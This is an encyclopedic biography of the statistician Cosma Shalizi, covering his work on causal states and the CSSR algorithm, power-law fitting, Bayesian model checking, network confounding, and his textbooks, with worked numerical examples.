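# Cosma Shalizi: from complexity physics to statistics at Carnegie Mellon

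## How did a physicist come to work on prediction and complexity?

Cosma Rohilla Shalizi (born 1974) is a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who trained as a physicist. He studies prediction from data whose parts depend on one another, such as a series of measurements over time. Before he joined a statistics department, he helped prove what the best possible predictor of such a series looks like and built an algorithm, CSSR, that estimates it from data.

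Carnegie Mellon University's *Cosma Shalizi* lists a physics degree from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1993 and a physics doctorate from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2001. Shalizi writes in *Personal* that he lived in Madison for five years, was at the Santa Fe Institute (a research centre for complex systems in New Mexico) from 1998 to 2002, and received his doctorate in May 2001. He then held a postdoctoral post at the University of Michigan's Center for the Study of Complex Systems from 2002 to 2005 and joined Carnegie Mellon in June 2005. The two accounts agree where they overlap, but the university's lists Santa Fe only as a postdoctoral post, although he spent most of his four years there as a graduate student.

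Shalizi seems to have started out among particle physicists, though the only evidence is a funding acknowledgement. In *Acknowledgements*, a page attached to an early online essay, he thanks a Department of Education fellowship administered by the phenomenology group in Madison's physics department. Phenomenology is the branch of high-energy theory that works out what particle experiments should find. He adds that the fellowship supported him "for quite different reasons" than the essay, and he names no particle-physics project. In *Cosma Shalizi*, a later description of his background for statisticians, he gave his original training as the statistical physics of complex systems, which have many strongly interdependent variables that can't be reduced to a few.

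Shalizi appears to have been interested in self-organisation before he moved to Santa Fe. He writes in *Research* that an experiment on the subject, published in 2004, was one he had promised eight years earlier, at the end of a piece called "Is the Primordial Soup Done Yet?". He would have made that promise in about 1996, while he was still in Madison.

At Santa Fe, Shalizi found a theory to work on and a collaborator, James Crutchfield. According to CITRIS's *James Crutchfield*, Crutchfield had been a research physicist at Berkeley since 1985, came to Santa Fe in 1997 and ran the Dynamics of Learning Group there. Shalizi spent his first postdoctoral year in that group. In their first joint paper, from 1999, they explained why thermodynamic depth, a proposed measure of complexity, did not work as its inventors had stated it, and repaired it using Crutchfield's idea of the causal state.

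In *People*, Shalizi calls Crutchfield "a former doctoral adviser". The "a" suggests he had at least one other, which would fit a Wisconsin degree with research done in New Mexico, but he names no second adviser there. He lists the Madison mathematician David Griffeath only as "my old professor".

### Causal states

A stochastic process is a sequence of random quantities, such as daily rainfall, the letters of a text or the firing of a neuron, in which later values may depend on earlier ones. The entropy of a random quantity X measures its uncertainty in bits and is defined as H[X] = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. The entropy rate of a process is the uncertainty per symbol over a long stretch. For a stationary process, whose probabilities do not change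 over time, it equals the uncertainty about the next symbol given the whole past.

A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of data that keeps all the information relevant to an estimate or prediction. For example, the number of heads in a hundred tosses is sufficient for estimating a coin's bias, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. A sufficient statistic for the future of a process would summarize its past without losing any information that helps predict what comes next.

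The causal states of a process are groups of its possible pasts, with two pasts in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced causal states in 1989, but nobody had published a proof that they were the simplest optimal summary of the past, or the only one. Shalizi and Crutchfield supplied both proofs in *Computational Mechanics* (1999).

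Sufficiency comes almost free. All the pasts in a group carry the same forecast, so a forecaster who knows only the group is as well placed as one who knows the entire past. And nobody can beat the entire past. For any summary R, H[future | R] ≥ H[future | past], because throwing information away never reduces uncertainty. (They call this the Old Country Lemma, since one would like to forget as much of the past as possible.)

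Causal states are also minimal, meaning that no perfect predictor has lower entropy. Suppose another summary of the past predicts equally well, but one of its groups mixes pasts from two different causal states. Its forecast for that group is an average of two different forecasts, and the entropy of a mixture is higher than the average entropy of its components. The summary therefore predicts worse, which contradicts the supposition. So every group in an equally good summary must lie inside a single causal state, and the summary can only subdivide causal states by keeping distinctions among pasts that make no difference to the future. Each group then determines its causal state, and a quantity computed from another never has higher entropy. If a summary has the same entropy as the causal states, it is the same grouping under other labels, except perhaps for pasts of probability zero.

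The entropy of the causal states, C = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s) over the states s, is the *statistical complexity* of the process: the average amount of information about the past needed for optimal prediction. It measures structure separately from randomness, which the entropy rate measures. Unlike the better-known Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence, it is not highest for pure noise. A fair coin has one causal state, because past tosses don't change the odds, so its statistical complexity is zero, the same as for a sequence that repeats one symbol forever. The alternating sequence 0101… has two equally likely states, so its statistical complexity is one bit, although its entropy rate is zero.

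The theorem shows that causal states are minimal for predicting futures of every length, but someone who wants to predict only the next few symbols can sometimes use less information about the past. The word "causal" is also meant in a weak sense. In 1999 Shalizi and Crutchfield defended it with a probabilistic version of Hume's idea that a cause is what the effect regularly follows. In 2004 Shalizi and a co-author wrote that it was unclear whether the states were causal in any stronger sense, and that they needed some name.

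Shalizi extended the programme in his 2001 dissertation, *Causal Architecture, Complexity, and Self-Organization in Time Series and Cellular Automata*, which proves optimality and uniqueness for four kinds of process, from input–output devices with no memory to cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, which all update at the same time by a rule that depends only on nearby cells. Shalizi complains in the abstract that scientists "know self-organization when they see it: except when we disagree", so he defined self-organisation as a rise in statistical complexity that the system itself produces.

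### The even process

The even process is a small example of what the theory can do. In this process, 1s come only in blocks of even length, with any number of 0s between them. Describing it requires two states. In state A the process emits 0 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. In state B it always emits 1 and returns to A.

These are its causal states, and the number of 1s since the most recent 0 determines which one the process is in. If that number is even, the process is in A and the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is odd, the block is unfinished and the next symbol must be 1.

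How often is the process in each state? It enters B only from A, half the time, so P(B) = ½ P(A). The two probabilities add to one, which gives P(A) = 2/3 and P(B) = 1/3. The statistical complexity is then

C = (2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits.

The next symbol has one bit of uncertainty in state A and none in state B, so the entropy rate is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 2/3 bit per symbol. A forecaster who ignored the past and knew only that 1s make up two thirds of the sequence would face 0.918 bits of uncertainty per symbol. Knowing the state reduces this by about a quarter of a bit. The 0.918 figure matches the complexity only by coincidence in this example.

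The usual tool for such sequences is a Markov chain of finite order, which predicts from the last n symbols and ignores anything earlier. No choice of n works here. Whether a 0 is followed by n 1s or by n + 1 of them, the last n symbols are all 1s, so the chain must make the same forecast. But only one of the two blocks has an even length and can end. A chain of order one, for instance, puts the probability of a 0 after a 1 at one quarter, when the true figure is always either one half or zero. Longer chains go wrong less often. A chain of order ten does so only when the last ten symbols are all 1s, which happens about one time in 32, but it needs a table of up to 1,024 contexts when two states would be enough.

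### From theorem to algorithm

All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the exact probabilities, which Shalizi and Crutchfield listed first among their restrictive assumptions. Referees noticed this too. A machine-learning conference rejected an early paper by the pair and, as Shalizi recalls, advised them to say more about how to implement the method in code. He thought the criticism was fair, and it helped push him towards algorithms.

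The result was Causal State Splitting Reconstruction (CSSR), which he devised with Kristina Klinkner, who published in those years as Kristina Lisa Shalizi. He dates it to his time as a postdoc, although a chapter of his dissertation already contains a cruder reconstruction algorithm. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, by Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield, gives the long account. He considers the 2004 conference paper by Shalizi and Shalizi, *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, clearer.

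CSSR starts with the simplest model, a single state, which treats the symbols as independent draws. It then looks at longer and longer recent histories, up to a maximum length that the user sets. For each history, it tests whether the frequencies of the next symbol differ significantly from those of the state that contains the history's shorter version. If they don't, the longer history joins that state. If they do, CSSR tries the other existing states and creates a new one only if none fits. Finally, it deletes states that the process leaves for good, then splits the remaining ones until the current state and the next symbol together always determine the next state.

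That last requirement matters because the tests check only the next symbol, whereas causal states must predict the whole future. If each state gives the right odds for the next symbol, and that symbol fixes the next state, then the next state gives the right odds for the symbol after it, and so on indefinitely.

On the even process, with enough data for the frequencies to settle, the testing phase sorts histories like this:

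| Recent history | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| A 0, then an even number of 1s (or none) | 1/2 | State A |
| A 0, then an odd number of 1s | 0 | State B |
| Only 1s, an odd number | 1/4 | Temporary |
| Only 1s, an even number (or no history yet) | 1/3 | Temporary |

The temporary groups hold histories too short to show where the current block began. They are no longer needed once a 0 has appeared, so the last phase deletes them. State A shows why CSSR can succeed where a close competitor, the variable-length Markov model, struggles. Both methods lengthen their histories as needed, but a state in a variable-length Markov model holds only one recent history, while a CSSR state can hold any number. State A must hold infinitely many: 0, 011, 01111 and so on.

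Shalizi and Shalizi state three conditions under which the algorithm finds the right states as the data grow. The odds of the future given a particular past must not change over time. The process must have finitely many causal states. Each state must contain at least one finite history that identifies it. For the even process, two symbols are enough, since 0 identifies A and 01 identifies B. With the maximum length set to one, the algorithm would never find B, however much data there was.

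The maximum history length has to be limited because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and most soon become too rare for anyone to estimate their odds. The usable length is roughly the logarithm of the number of observations divided by the entropy rate. Ten thousand binary symbols support histories of about thirteen symbols, on the cautious assumption that the entropy rate is at its maximum. CSSR cannot recover a process from that much data if its states can be told apart only by longer histories. Small samples also cause the opposite problem, in which the program creates states out of chance fluctuations, and the user's choice of significance level controls how many. In simulations of the even process, with thirty runs at each sample size, CSSR found the right states when it had enough data, and its prediction error shrank with the square root of the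 sample size.

A little noise can break the condition of finitely many states. If a faulty instrument flips each symbol of the even process with some small probability, a 0 no longer proves that the process is in A. Every additional symbol of the past then shifts the odds slightly, and the process has infinitely many states instead of two. Real measurements are usually noisy, so CSSR's output on real data is better read as an approximation whose detail depends on the sample than as the structure of the source. The Santa Fe Institute's *Cosma Shalizi* still lists other groups that have used CSSR in crystallography, geophysics, ecology and natural language processing, among other fields.

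### Testing for self-organisation

The experiment he had promised in Madison needed one more extension, from sequences to grids. Shalizi, Shalizi and Robert Haslinger, who worked at Massachusetts General Hospital and Los Alamos, published it in 2004 in *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors*. Physicists had tried to measure self-organisation as a fall in thermodynamic entropy. The three researchers objected that some very cold systems have almost no entropy and no visible organisation, while living things, which are organised if anything is, are never in low-entropy states.

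They instead used the dissertation's definition, under which a system has organised itself if its statistical complexity has risen and outside influence does not account for the whole rise. On a grid, the relevant past of a cell is every earlier cell that could have affected it, and its future is every later cell that it could affect. Two pasts belong to the same causal state when they give the same odds for the cell's future. A program estimates the states at each moment by clustering the observed pasts, then computes the entropy of the states.

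The test cases were cyclic cellular automata, simple models of media, such as heart tissue, that carry waves of excitation. Each cell has one of four colours, arranged in a cycle. It advances to the next colour if at least T of its eight neighbours have that colour, and otherwise stays the same. The researchers ran a 300 × 300 grid from random starting colours, thirty times for each T from 1 to 4. Griffeath and two colleagues had worked out a mathematical theory of these patterns in 1991, so the researchers knew what to expect. At T = 1 the cells flicker through the cycle without large-scale order. At T = 2 rotating spiral waves take over the grid. At T = 3 there is a kind of turbulence, and at T = 4 the colours freeze into solid blocks.

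By eye, the trio judged spirals more organised than turbulence and turbulence more organised than frozen blocks, but they could not rank the flickering. Measured complexity rose from the random start and levelled off at all four settings. It was highest for the spirals, followed by turbulence, the frozen blocks and the flickering. At T = 3 the curve dipped slightly after its peak, which they attributed to spirals forming, breaking up and leaving debris that obstructs new ones.

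The measure reproduced the researchers' three judgements and settled the case they could not judge. This is decent evidence that it tracks what people mean by organisation, but the evidence comes from one family of models, and the researchers tested the measure they had designed against their own intuitions. They did not run an entropy measure on the same grids for comparison. The estimated complexity also grew with the size of the grid before approaching a limit, so figures from grids of different sizes are not directly comparable. In a closed simulation, any rise in complexity comes from the system itself. The researchers said they had no way to tell how much of a rise was the system's own doing when it receives structured input from outside, as an animal's brain does.

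In *The Computational Structure of Spike Trains*, Haslinger, Klinkner and Shalizi (2009) next adapted CSSR to the electrical pulses of neurons, to estimate how much structure a cell's firing has and to detect the influence of outside stimuli. The same group, with the physicist Cristopher Moore and others, used local complexity as a filter to pick out coherent structures in cellular automata without prior knowledge of the rule.

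Moore had known Shalizi since the Santa Fe years, when Shalizi ran simulations for Moore's 1999 paper on magnetic models. In a 2003 preprint, they applied causal states to physics, where the idea had originated. Thermodynamics describes a gas by a few large-scale quantities, such as temperature and pressure, rather than by its individual molecules. Moore and Shalizi asked whether those quantities are facts about the gas or only about what an observer happens to know. They answered that the quantities are causal states. The observer chooses what to measure, and the dynamics of the gas then determine which summary of those measurements predicts best. A journal published the paper in 2025, by which time Shalizi had spent two decades in a statistics department.

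## What has he contributed to statistics at Carnegie Mellon?

Shalizi came to the statistics department in June 2005 as a visiting assistant professor. He became a regular assistant professor in August 2006, according to Wikipedia, and won tenure in early 2014. Carnegie Mellon lists him as an associate professor of statistics, with joint appointments in machine learning, the Center for the Neural Basis of Cognition and the Heinz College, its school of public policy. He is also on the external faculty of the Santa Fe Institute.

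He announced his tenure on his fortieth birthday in a blog post, *On Reaching the Clearing at the End of the Tenure Track* (2014). He wrote that he was relieved and pleased but couldn't feel triumphant, because he knew people who would be at least as good in such a job and didn't have one. In the few weeks since the decision, he had received rejections for two papers and a grant proposal, and someone had beaten him to an idea he had worked on for more than a year. A month like that at the wrong time could have ended his career. He thought that tenure at a major university generally takes productive scholarship, "but you also don't get it without being crazily lucky".

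Much of his best-known work from those years concerns conclusions that other researchers were drawing too easily from their data.

### Power laws

The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in 2000, but the largest had eight million, so the average is a poor summary of their sizes. Many scientists describe quantities that vary this widely with a power law, in which the probability of a value x is proportional to x^−α for every x above some minimum, x_min. If α is 2.5, about one value in 32 exceeds ten times the minimum, and one in 1,000 exceeds a hundred times.

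Taking logarithms gives ln p(x) = constant − α ln x, so a power law makes a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Since Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the late 19th century, researchers have plotted histograms this way, looked for a line and estimated α from its slope. But other distributions also look fairly straight over the range that most data cover. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a log-normal distribution (whose logarithms follow a bell curve), and all three samples looked roughly straight.

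Fitting a regression line doesn't solve the problem, because the line can account for most of the variance even when the data don't follow a power law. The estimated slope can also be badly wrong. On 10,000 simulated values with a true α of 2.5, a line through the histogram gave an estimate of about 1.4, with a calculated margin of error of only 0.05.

Aaron Clauset was then at the Santa Fe Institute, and Mark Newman was a physicist at Michigan, where Shalizi had been a postdoc. (Shalizi and Newman had already worked together on maps of the 2004 presidential election, the only work of his, Shalizi says, that ever drew hate mail.) The three recommend maximum likelihood, which picks the α that makes the observed data most probable. For n continuous measurements x_i, the logarithm of that probability is

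L = n ln(α − 1) − n ln x_min − α Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives n/(α − 1) = Σ ln(x_i/x_min), and therefore

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

For the measurements 1, 2, 4 and 8, with x_min = 1, the logarithms are 0, 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. They add up to 4.159, so α = 1 + 4/4.159 ≈ 1.96. The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, or 0.48, which makes the estimate nearly useless. Clauset and his co-authors advise having at least about 50 observations. The formula also fails for whole-number data with a small minimum. On simulated integers with a true α of 2.5 and a minimum of 1, it gave 4.46, so counts need a different version.

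The formula was old, and in 2004 *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* had recommended maximum likelihood and a test of fit. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman added a complete procedure, free software for it, and a large trial on real data.

The procedure also has to find x_min, since most real quantities follow a power law only in their upper range, if at all. A minimum that is too low includes data that don't belong to the power law, and one that is too high discards good data. For each candidate minimum, the procedure fits α to the values above it, then measures the largest gap between the proportion of data above any value and the proportion the fitted law predicts. It chooses the minimum for which this gap, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is smallest. The method did well in simulations, but the paper doesn't prove that it finds the right answer as the amount of data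 grows. Shalizi still listed that proof as an open project years later in *Areas of Interest*.

The best-fitting power law may still fit badly. To check, the program simulates a thousand or more data sets from the fitted model, fits a new power law to each, and measures how far each data set lies from its own fitted curve. It refits each time because the real data were also compared with a curve fitted to them. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets that lie further from their curves than the real data do from theirs. If it is 0.1 or less, the researchers reject the power law. Otherwise, they compare it with other distributions by checking which makes the data more probable and whether the difference is too large to be chance.

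They tried this on 24 data sets that people had suspected of following power laws. Seventeen passed the test of fit and seven failed. After the comparison with rivals, their verdicts were:

| Support for a power law | Data sets |
|---|---|
| Good | Word frequencies in *Moby-Dick* |
| Moderate: rivals are also plausible | Bird sightings, blackouts, book sales, city populations, religions, wars, citations, mathematicians' papers, protein interactions, terrorist attacks |
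| Only with a cut-off that thins the extreme tail | Wildfires, solar flares, earthquakes, surnames, web hits, web links, internet connections, phone calls, email address books, mammal species per genus |
| None | Web download sizes, the fortunes of the richest Americans, a bacterium's metabolic network |

Even the one "good" rating, for *Moby-Dick*, looks too high, because the comparison between the power law and the log-normal was too close to call, as it was for most of the other data sets. Some of the passes are also weak evidence, because a power law is hard to reject with a small sample. The religions data set passed with only 39 observations above the minimum.

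How much this matters depends on the use. An engineer planning for overloads may only need to know that very large values are fairly common. But two curves that fit the existing data equally well can give very different predictions for earthquakes larger than any on record. Shalizi calls the paper his most cited.

### Checking Bayesian models

Large samples cause the opposite problem. Every model in social science is a simplification, so any of them will be rejected given enough data. Shalizi worked with Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University and a leading Bayesian, on the question of why anyone should test a model that everyone knows to be false.

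In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) thought Bayesian methods valuable but argued that a common view of their role in science is mostly wrong. Bayesian methods start with a prior distribution, which gives each candidate model or parameter value a probability. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the data under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. On the view they criticized, science consists of watching the posterior probabilities of competing theories rise and fall.

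Their central complaint is that Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the hypotheses being considered. Suppose the data are the first 100 symbols of the alternating sequence 0101…, and an analyst considers two explanations, a fair coin and a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.7. The fair coin makes these data (0.25/0.21)^50 ≈ 6,000 times as probable as the other coin does. From even prior odds, its posterior probability rises above 99.9%. Yet the sequence isn't random, since each symbol determines the next.

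Shalizi had studied this situation in general in a 2009 paper on Bayesian updating when every candidate is false. He found that updating works like natural selection, with the probability of the data in the role of fitness. After n observations, and under some technical conditions,

posterior(θ) ≈ prior(θ) × exp(−n[d(θ) − d*]),

where d(θ) measures how far candidate θ is from the truth, per observation, and d* is the smallest such distance on the list. In the coin example, d is 0.693 for the fair coin and 0.780 for the biased one, and exp(100 × 0.087) gives the factor of 6,000 again. The survivor is the least bad candidate by this measure. It may still be useless for what the scientist wants to know.

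Gelman and Shalizi's remedy is to check the fitted model against the data. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates new data sets of the same size and checks whether they resemble the real one. For the coin, the analyst can usefully compare how often the symbol changes. It would change about 50 times out of a possible 99 in the simulated data sets, but it changes every time in the real one. The analyst can therefore reject the fair-coin model without having a better one.

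Testing a false model is worthwhile because the way it fails can suggest where to look for a better one. Gelman's group had modelled how income affected votes in American presidential elections. Their first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Its curves didn't fit the survey averages, so they let the effect of income differ by state. They then found that the voting gap between rich and poor was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. A later version failed when they tried to estimate the votes of different ethnic groups after the 2008 election, and they expanded it again.

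Shalizi and his coauthor treat the prior as one more assumption to test. They see it as a way to make estimates less sensitive to quirks of the data. They point out that it can hardly express what statisticians believe before they see the data, because most statisticians don't believe that any of their models is true.

Mark Schervish, a colleague of Shalizi's at Carnegie Mellon, had objected to this sort of testing in a 1995 textbook. If the list contains every model the analyst is willing to entertain, then rejecting the whole list means giving up on probability models altogether. If the analyst is willing to entertain others, the analyst should add them and apply Bayes' rule to the longer list. Schervish concluded that, either way, a test without a specific alternative has no place in Bayesian statistics. Gelman and Shalizi replied that nobody can write down every model that might be right,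 or could work with such a list if they had it. Physicists around 1900 could tell that Newtonian physics was in serious trouble before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

The reply is convincing about practice. Gelman and Shalizi agree with Schervish that the analyst should end up with a larger model. They disagree about how the analyst discovers the need for one, and in the coin example the posterior does not show that need.

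Shalizi was an unusual partner for Gelman on a paper about Bayesian statistics. A contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) remarked on his "anti-Bayesian preferences". Mayo is a philosopher who holds that a claim earns support only by passing tests that would probably have exposed its errors. On her blog, *Cosma Shalizi gets tenure (at last!) (metastat announcement)* called him "a leading error statistician". A psychology journal published the paper in 2013 with five comments, which Gelman listed in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)* (2013). Two of them, one by John Kruschke and the other by Richard Morey and two colleagues, argued for checking models in a fully Bayesian way.

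Shalizi and Schervish also worked with Daniel McDonald on how far to trust forecasts. Statistical learning theory can bound a model's future errors, but its standard results assume independent observations. Successive values of a time series depend on one another, so a thousand of them may carry much less information than a thousand independent ones. The three devised ways to estimate from the data how quickly this dependence fades, and derived bounds on forecasting error for such series. They hoped to reform how economists evaluate macroeconomic forecasts.

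### Friends who act alike

Shalizi has also studied how people in a social network depend on one another. In 2007, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reported that obesity seemed to spread from friend to friend. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010), Shalizi and Andrew Thomas, a colleague in the statistics department, asked whether data like theirs could ever show contagion. *Contagion* here means that one person's behaviour influences another's, and *homophily* means that similar people tend to become friends.

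Their example is the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian and Joey are friends, and each has a hidden trait, a taste for thrills. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, one arrow runs from each boy's trait to his own behaviour and another runs from it to their friendship, because thrill-seekers befriend each other. An arrow from Joey's jump yesterday to Ian's jump today would represent influence.

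Even without the final arrow, Joey's jump still predicts Ian's, because it suggests that Joey is a thrill-seeker, their friendship suggests that Ian is one too, and thrill-seekers jump. If the two people were picked at random, one person's jump would not help predict the other's. The link appears because the researcher looks only at pairs of friends. In a later paper, Shalizi borrowed a colleague's description of a social network as "a machine for creating selection bias".

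An invented example shows how complete the confusion can be. Suppose half of people are thrill-seekers, who jump with probability 0.5, and everyone else jumps with probability 0.1. Four in five friendships are between people of the same type, and nobody influences anyone else.

- If Joey jumped, he is a thrill-seeker with probability 0.25/0.30 = 0.83. Ian is then one with probability 0.70, and jumps with probability 0.38.
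- If Joey didn't jump, the same steps give 0.36, 0.41 and 0.27.

In a second hypothetical world without the trait, friendships form at random and influence is real. People jump with probability 0.38 if their friend jumped yesterday and 0.27 if not. A researcher who recorded what friends did on those two days would see the same frequencies in both worlds, but holding Joey back would make Ian safer only in the second.

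Shalizi and Thomas proved that, without further assumptions, no analysis of such data can recover the strength of influence when a hidden trait shapes both friendship and behaviour. Taking account of past behaviour doesn't help, nor does adding a third friend or assuming that all the variables are linearly related. Researchers have to measure at least every part of the trait that affects friendship or every part that affects behaviour. One careful study of how an online service spread had matched users on 46 characteristics, but some other characteristic could still have affected both who their friends were and whether they adopted the service.

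Christakis and Fowler had a cleverer argument, which used friendships that only one person reports. Suppose Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian. If Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's, influence seems the natural explanation, since each is equally similar to the other. Shalizi and Thomas answered with a simulation of 400 people who varied in a hidden trait and had no influence on one another. Similar people tended to become friends, and each person named one friend, with a preference for people near the middle of the trait's range. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the named friend's behaviour was the better predictor, when a fair test would have given about half. The simulation shows that the argument can fail, but not how often it fails in real networks.

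Copying among friends can also make social group appear to determine taste. In another simulation, people made their first choices by tossing a coin and then kept copying their friends. Since friends tended to belong to the same social group, each group drifted towards its own choice, and a survey would have found that group membership predicted taste. In a single run, the association appeared, vanished and came back reversed. Studies that explain people's tastes by their social class face this problem even if they never mention networks.

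### An exception

Shalizi and Thomas saw one possible solution. If similar people cluster together, the clusters might serve as a proxy for the hidden trait. They expected this to fail in general unless the pattern of friendships was a sufficient statistic of the kind Shalizi had studied in Santa Fe, so that once the friendships were known, people's behaviour gave no further information about their groups.

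In *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (2016), Shalizi and Edward McFowland, then at the University of Minnesota, found two kinds of network where something close to this holds. In the first, everyone belongs to one of a fixed number of communities, and the chance of a tie between two people depends only on their communities. In the second, everyone has a position in a continuous space, and the chance of a tie between two people falls as the distance between them grows.

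The method first estimates each person's location C from the whole network and then fits the equation

Y_i(t+1) = α₀ + α₁Y_i(t) + β Σ_j A_ij Y_j(t) + γC_i + noise.

Here Y_i(t) is person i's behaviour at time t, and A_ij is 1 if j can influence i and 0 otherwise. The sum adds up the earlier behaviour of i's friends, and β is the strength of influence. Errors in the estimated locations would bias the estimate of β, but a bigger network gives more evidence about where each person belongs. When the locations are communities, the chance of misplacing even one person shrinks exponentially as the network grows, and so does the bias. When the locations are continuous, the guarantee is weaker and relies on a result from the doctoral thesis of Dena Asta, one of Shalizi's students.

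The conditions are strict. The network must have formed exactly according to one of the two models, and the researcher must know which one, along with either the number of communities or the geometry of the space and how the chance of a tie depends on distance. Any other lasting trait that affects behaviour must be unrelated to location, and the various effects on behaviour must simply add up. Human friendships are unlikely to meet all these conditions exactly. If the hidden trait has both a discrete part, such as a school, and a continuous part, such as a taste for risk, then according to the paper no known method recovers all of it. In any finite network, the bias can still be large if the trait strongly affects behaviour, and researchers rarely know how strong that effect is.

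## What has he written for students and general readers?

The difference between predicting something and explaining it, which makes data about friends hard to interpret, is also a main theme of Shalizi's teaching. He teaches it to undergraduates in *Advanced Data Analysis from an Elementary Point of View*, a draft textbook that began as lecture notes for a one-semester course at Carnegie Mellon. Its four parts cover regression and its extensions, distributions and hidden structure, causal inference, and dependent data. On the page for *36-402, Undergraduate Advanced Data Analysis, Section A* (2017), he told students that by the end of the course they should be able to choose a method for an unfamiliar problem, run it in software and judge the results. One year, a Carnegie Mellon course page advertised a prize for the student who found the most errors in the draft by 1 May.

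### A straight line through a curve

Linear regression predicts one quantity, Y, from another, X, with a straight line a + bX. The usual treatment assumes that the true relationship is a straight line too. In *The Truth about Linear Regression* (2019), the book's second chapter, Shalizi starts without that assumption and calls the line "a choice, not a hypothesis". The line with the smallest average squared error has

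b = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) and a = E[Y] − b E[X],

where E means an average, Var(X) measures how spread out X is, and Cov(X, Y) measures how far X and Y rise and fall together. Nothing here requires a straight relationship, so a curve has a best line as well.

His example is Y = √X plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. If X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the covariance of X and Y is 2/5 − (1/2)(2/3) = 1/15 and the variance of X is 1/12, so the best line's slope is 0.8 and its intercept is about 0.27. This line predicts well, because it typically misses the curve by about 0.05, which is no larger than the noise. But the slope depends on which values of X the analyst sees. If X runs from 2 to 3, the curve is flatter and the best line is about 0.79 + 0.32X. Someone who took the first line for a law and applied it at X = 2.5 would predict 2.27, when the true average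 is 1.58.

R², the usual measure of fit, does not show this. It is the share of Y's variance that the line accounts for. In Shalizi's simulated samples it was 0.92 for the first range and 0.77 for the second, even though the second line follows its part of the curve about twenty times more closely. The second R² is lower because the curve climbs less over that range, so noise makes up a larger share of the variation. When he pooled these samples with a third, R² rose to 0.96, although the pooled line wasn't a good approximation to any part of the curve.

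Slopes can also shift because of something nobody measured. Suppose Y is X + Z plus a little noise, X and Z both have a variance of one, and the analyst records only X. The best slope is then one plus the correlation between X and Z. If that correlation moves from 0.1 to −0.1, the slope falls from 1.1 to 0.9, though X and Z affect Y exactly as before. (In Shalizi's samples of 100 points, it fell from 1.2 to 0.74.)

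He then asks students to imagine a survey of every car in Pittsburgh that records its top speed over a week and how often its owner waxes it. The two would surely be correlated, even after the analyst added many other variables to the regression. Nobody would conclude that wax makes cars faster, but Shalizi thinks people in many applied fields draw similar conclusions, for example about advertisements and sales. A regression predicts how fast the often-waxed cars in the same population will be. It shows whether waxing makes cars faster only in special cases, such as an experiment that assigns the waxing at random, so he warns against using it thoughtlessly to infer causes.

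### Drafts and abandoned books

Cambridge University Press has a contract for the textbook, but Shalizi has not finished it. Its web page lists missed deadlines from the end of 2013 to 2019, and then "when I can manage". In February 2025 he was still working on the index and looking for at least 50 pages to cut. He has promised to keep a near-final version online for free.

His other teaching texts are also free drafts. *The Truth About Linear Regression*, which has the same title as the chapter, collects his notes from a more basic course in 2015. He tried to teach the subject "as though statistics had made some progress since 1960", with less theory that assumes bell-shaped noise and a correct model, and more computer-intensive methods that still work when those assumptions fail. He thinks he didn't go far enough. A University of Toronto lesson with the same title presents his material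 as a list of "lies about linear regression".

*Almost None of the Theory of Stochastic Processes* is for graduate students who already know probability in its most rigorous form. In his 2006 syllabus for the course behind it, Shalizi gave two aims: to extend the limit theorems of probability from independent to dependent variables, and the study of dynamical systems from deterministic to random change. He put understanding ahead of rigour. The manuscript (Shalizi and Kontorovich, 2007) goes from Markov processes through long-run averages and information theory to the prediction of partly hidden processes. Aryeh Kontorovich wrote the part on measure concentration, the study of how tightly functions of many random quantities cluster around their typical values. Shalizi's home page describes a 270-page manuscript, but the December 2007 version has 331, and its table of contents marks some chapters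 as still to be written.

A fourth book, *The Statistical Analysis of Complex Systems Models*, would have joined his two fields. In it, he explains that researchers had good guides to building such models but no systematic account of how to fit them to data, test them and compare them. The manuscript was due to a publisher in autumn 2009. By 2018 he had not really worked on it for a decade, and some of the material had gone into his other teaching notes.

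He listed both of these among his abandoned projects in *The Books I Am Not Going to Write* (2025), because he had not taught the courses since 2007 and 2008. The manuscripts really are unfinished, though he posted the list on April Fools' Day. He gave up a book on the statistics of inequality because he expected "grief from every direction", and a corrected version of W. Ross Ashby's cybernetics classic *Design for a Brain* because only about five other people would care. His reason for not writing another book was "I probably should write it." It would have paired persuasive arguments with evidence that the world doesn't work that way, such as Garrett Hardin's tragedy of the commons with Elinor Ostrom's research.

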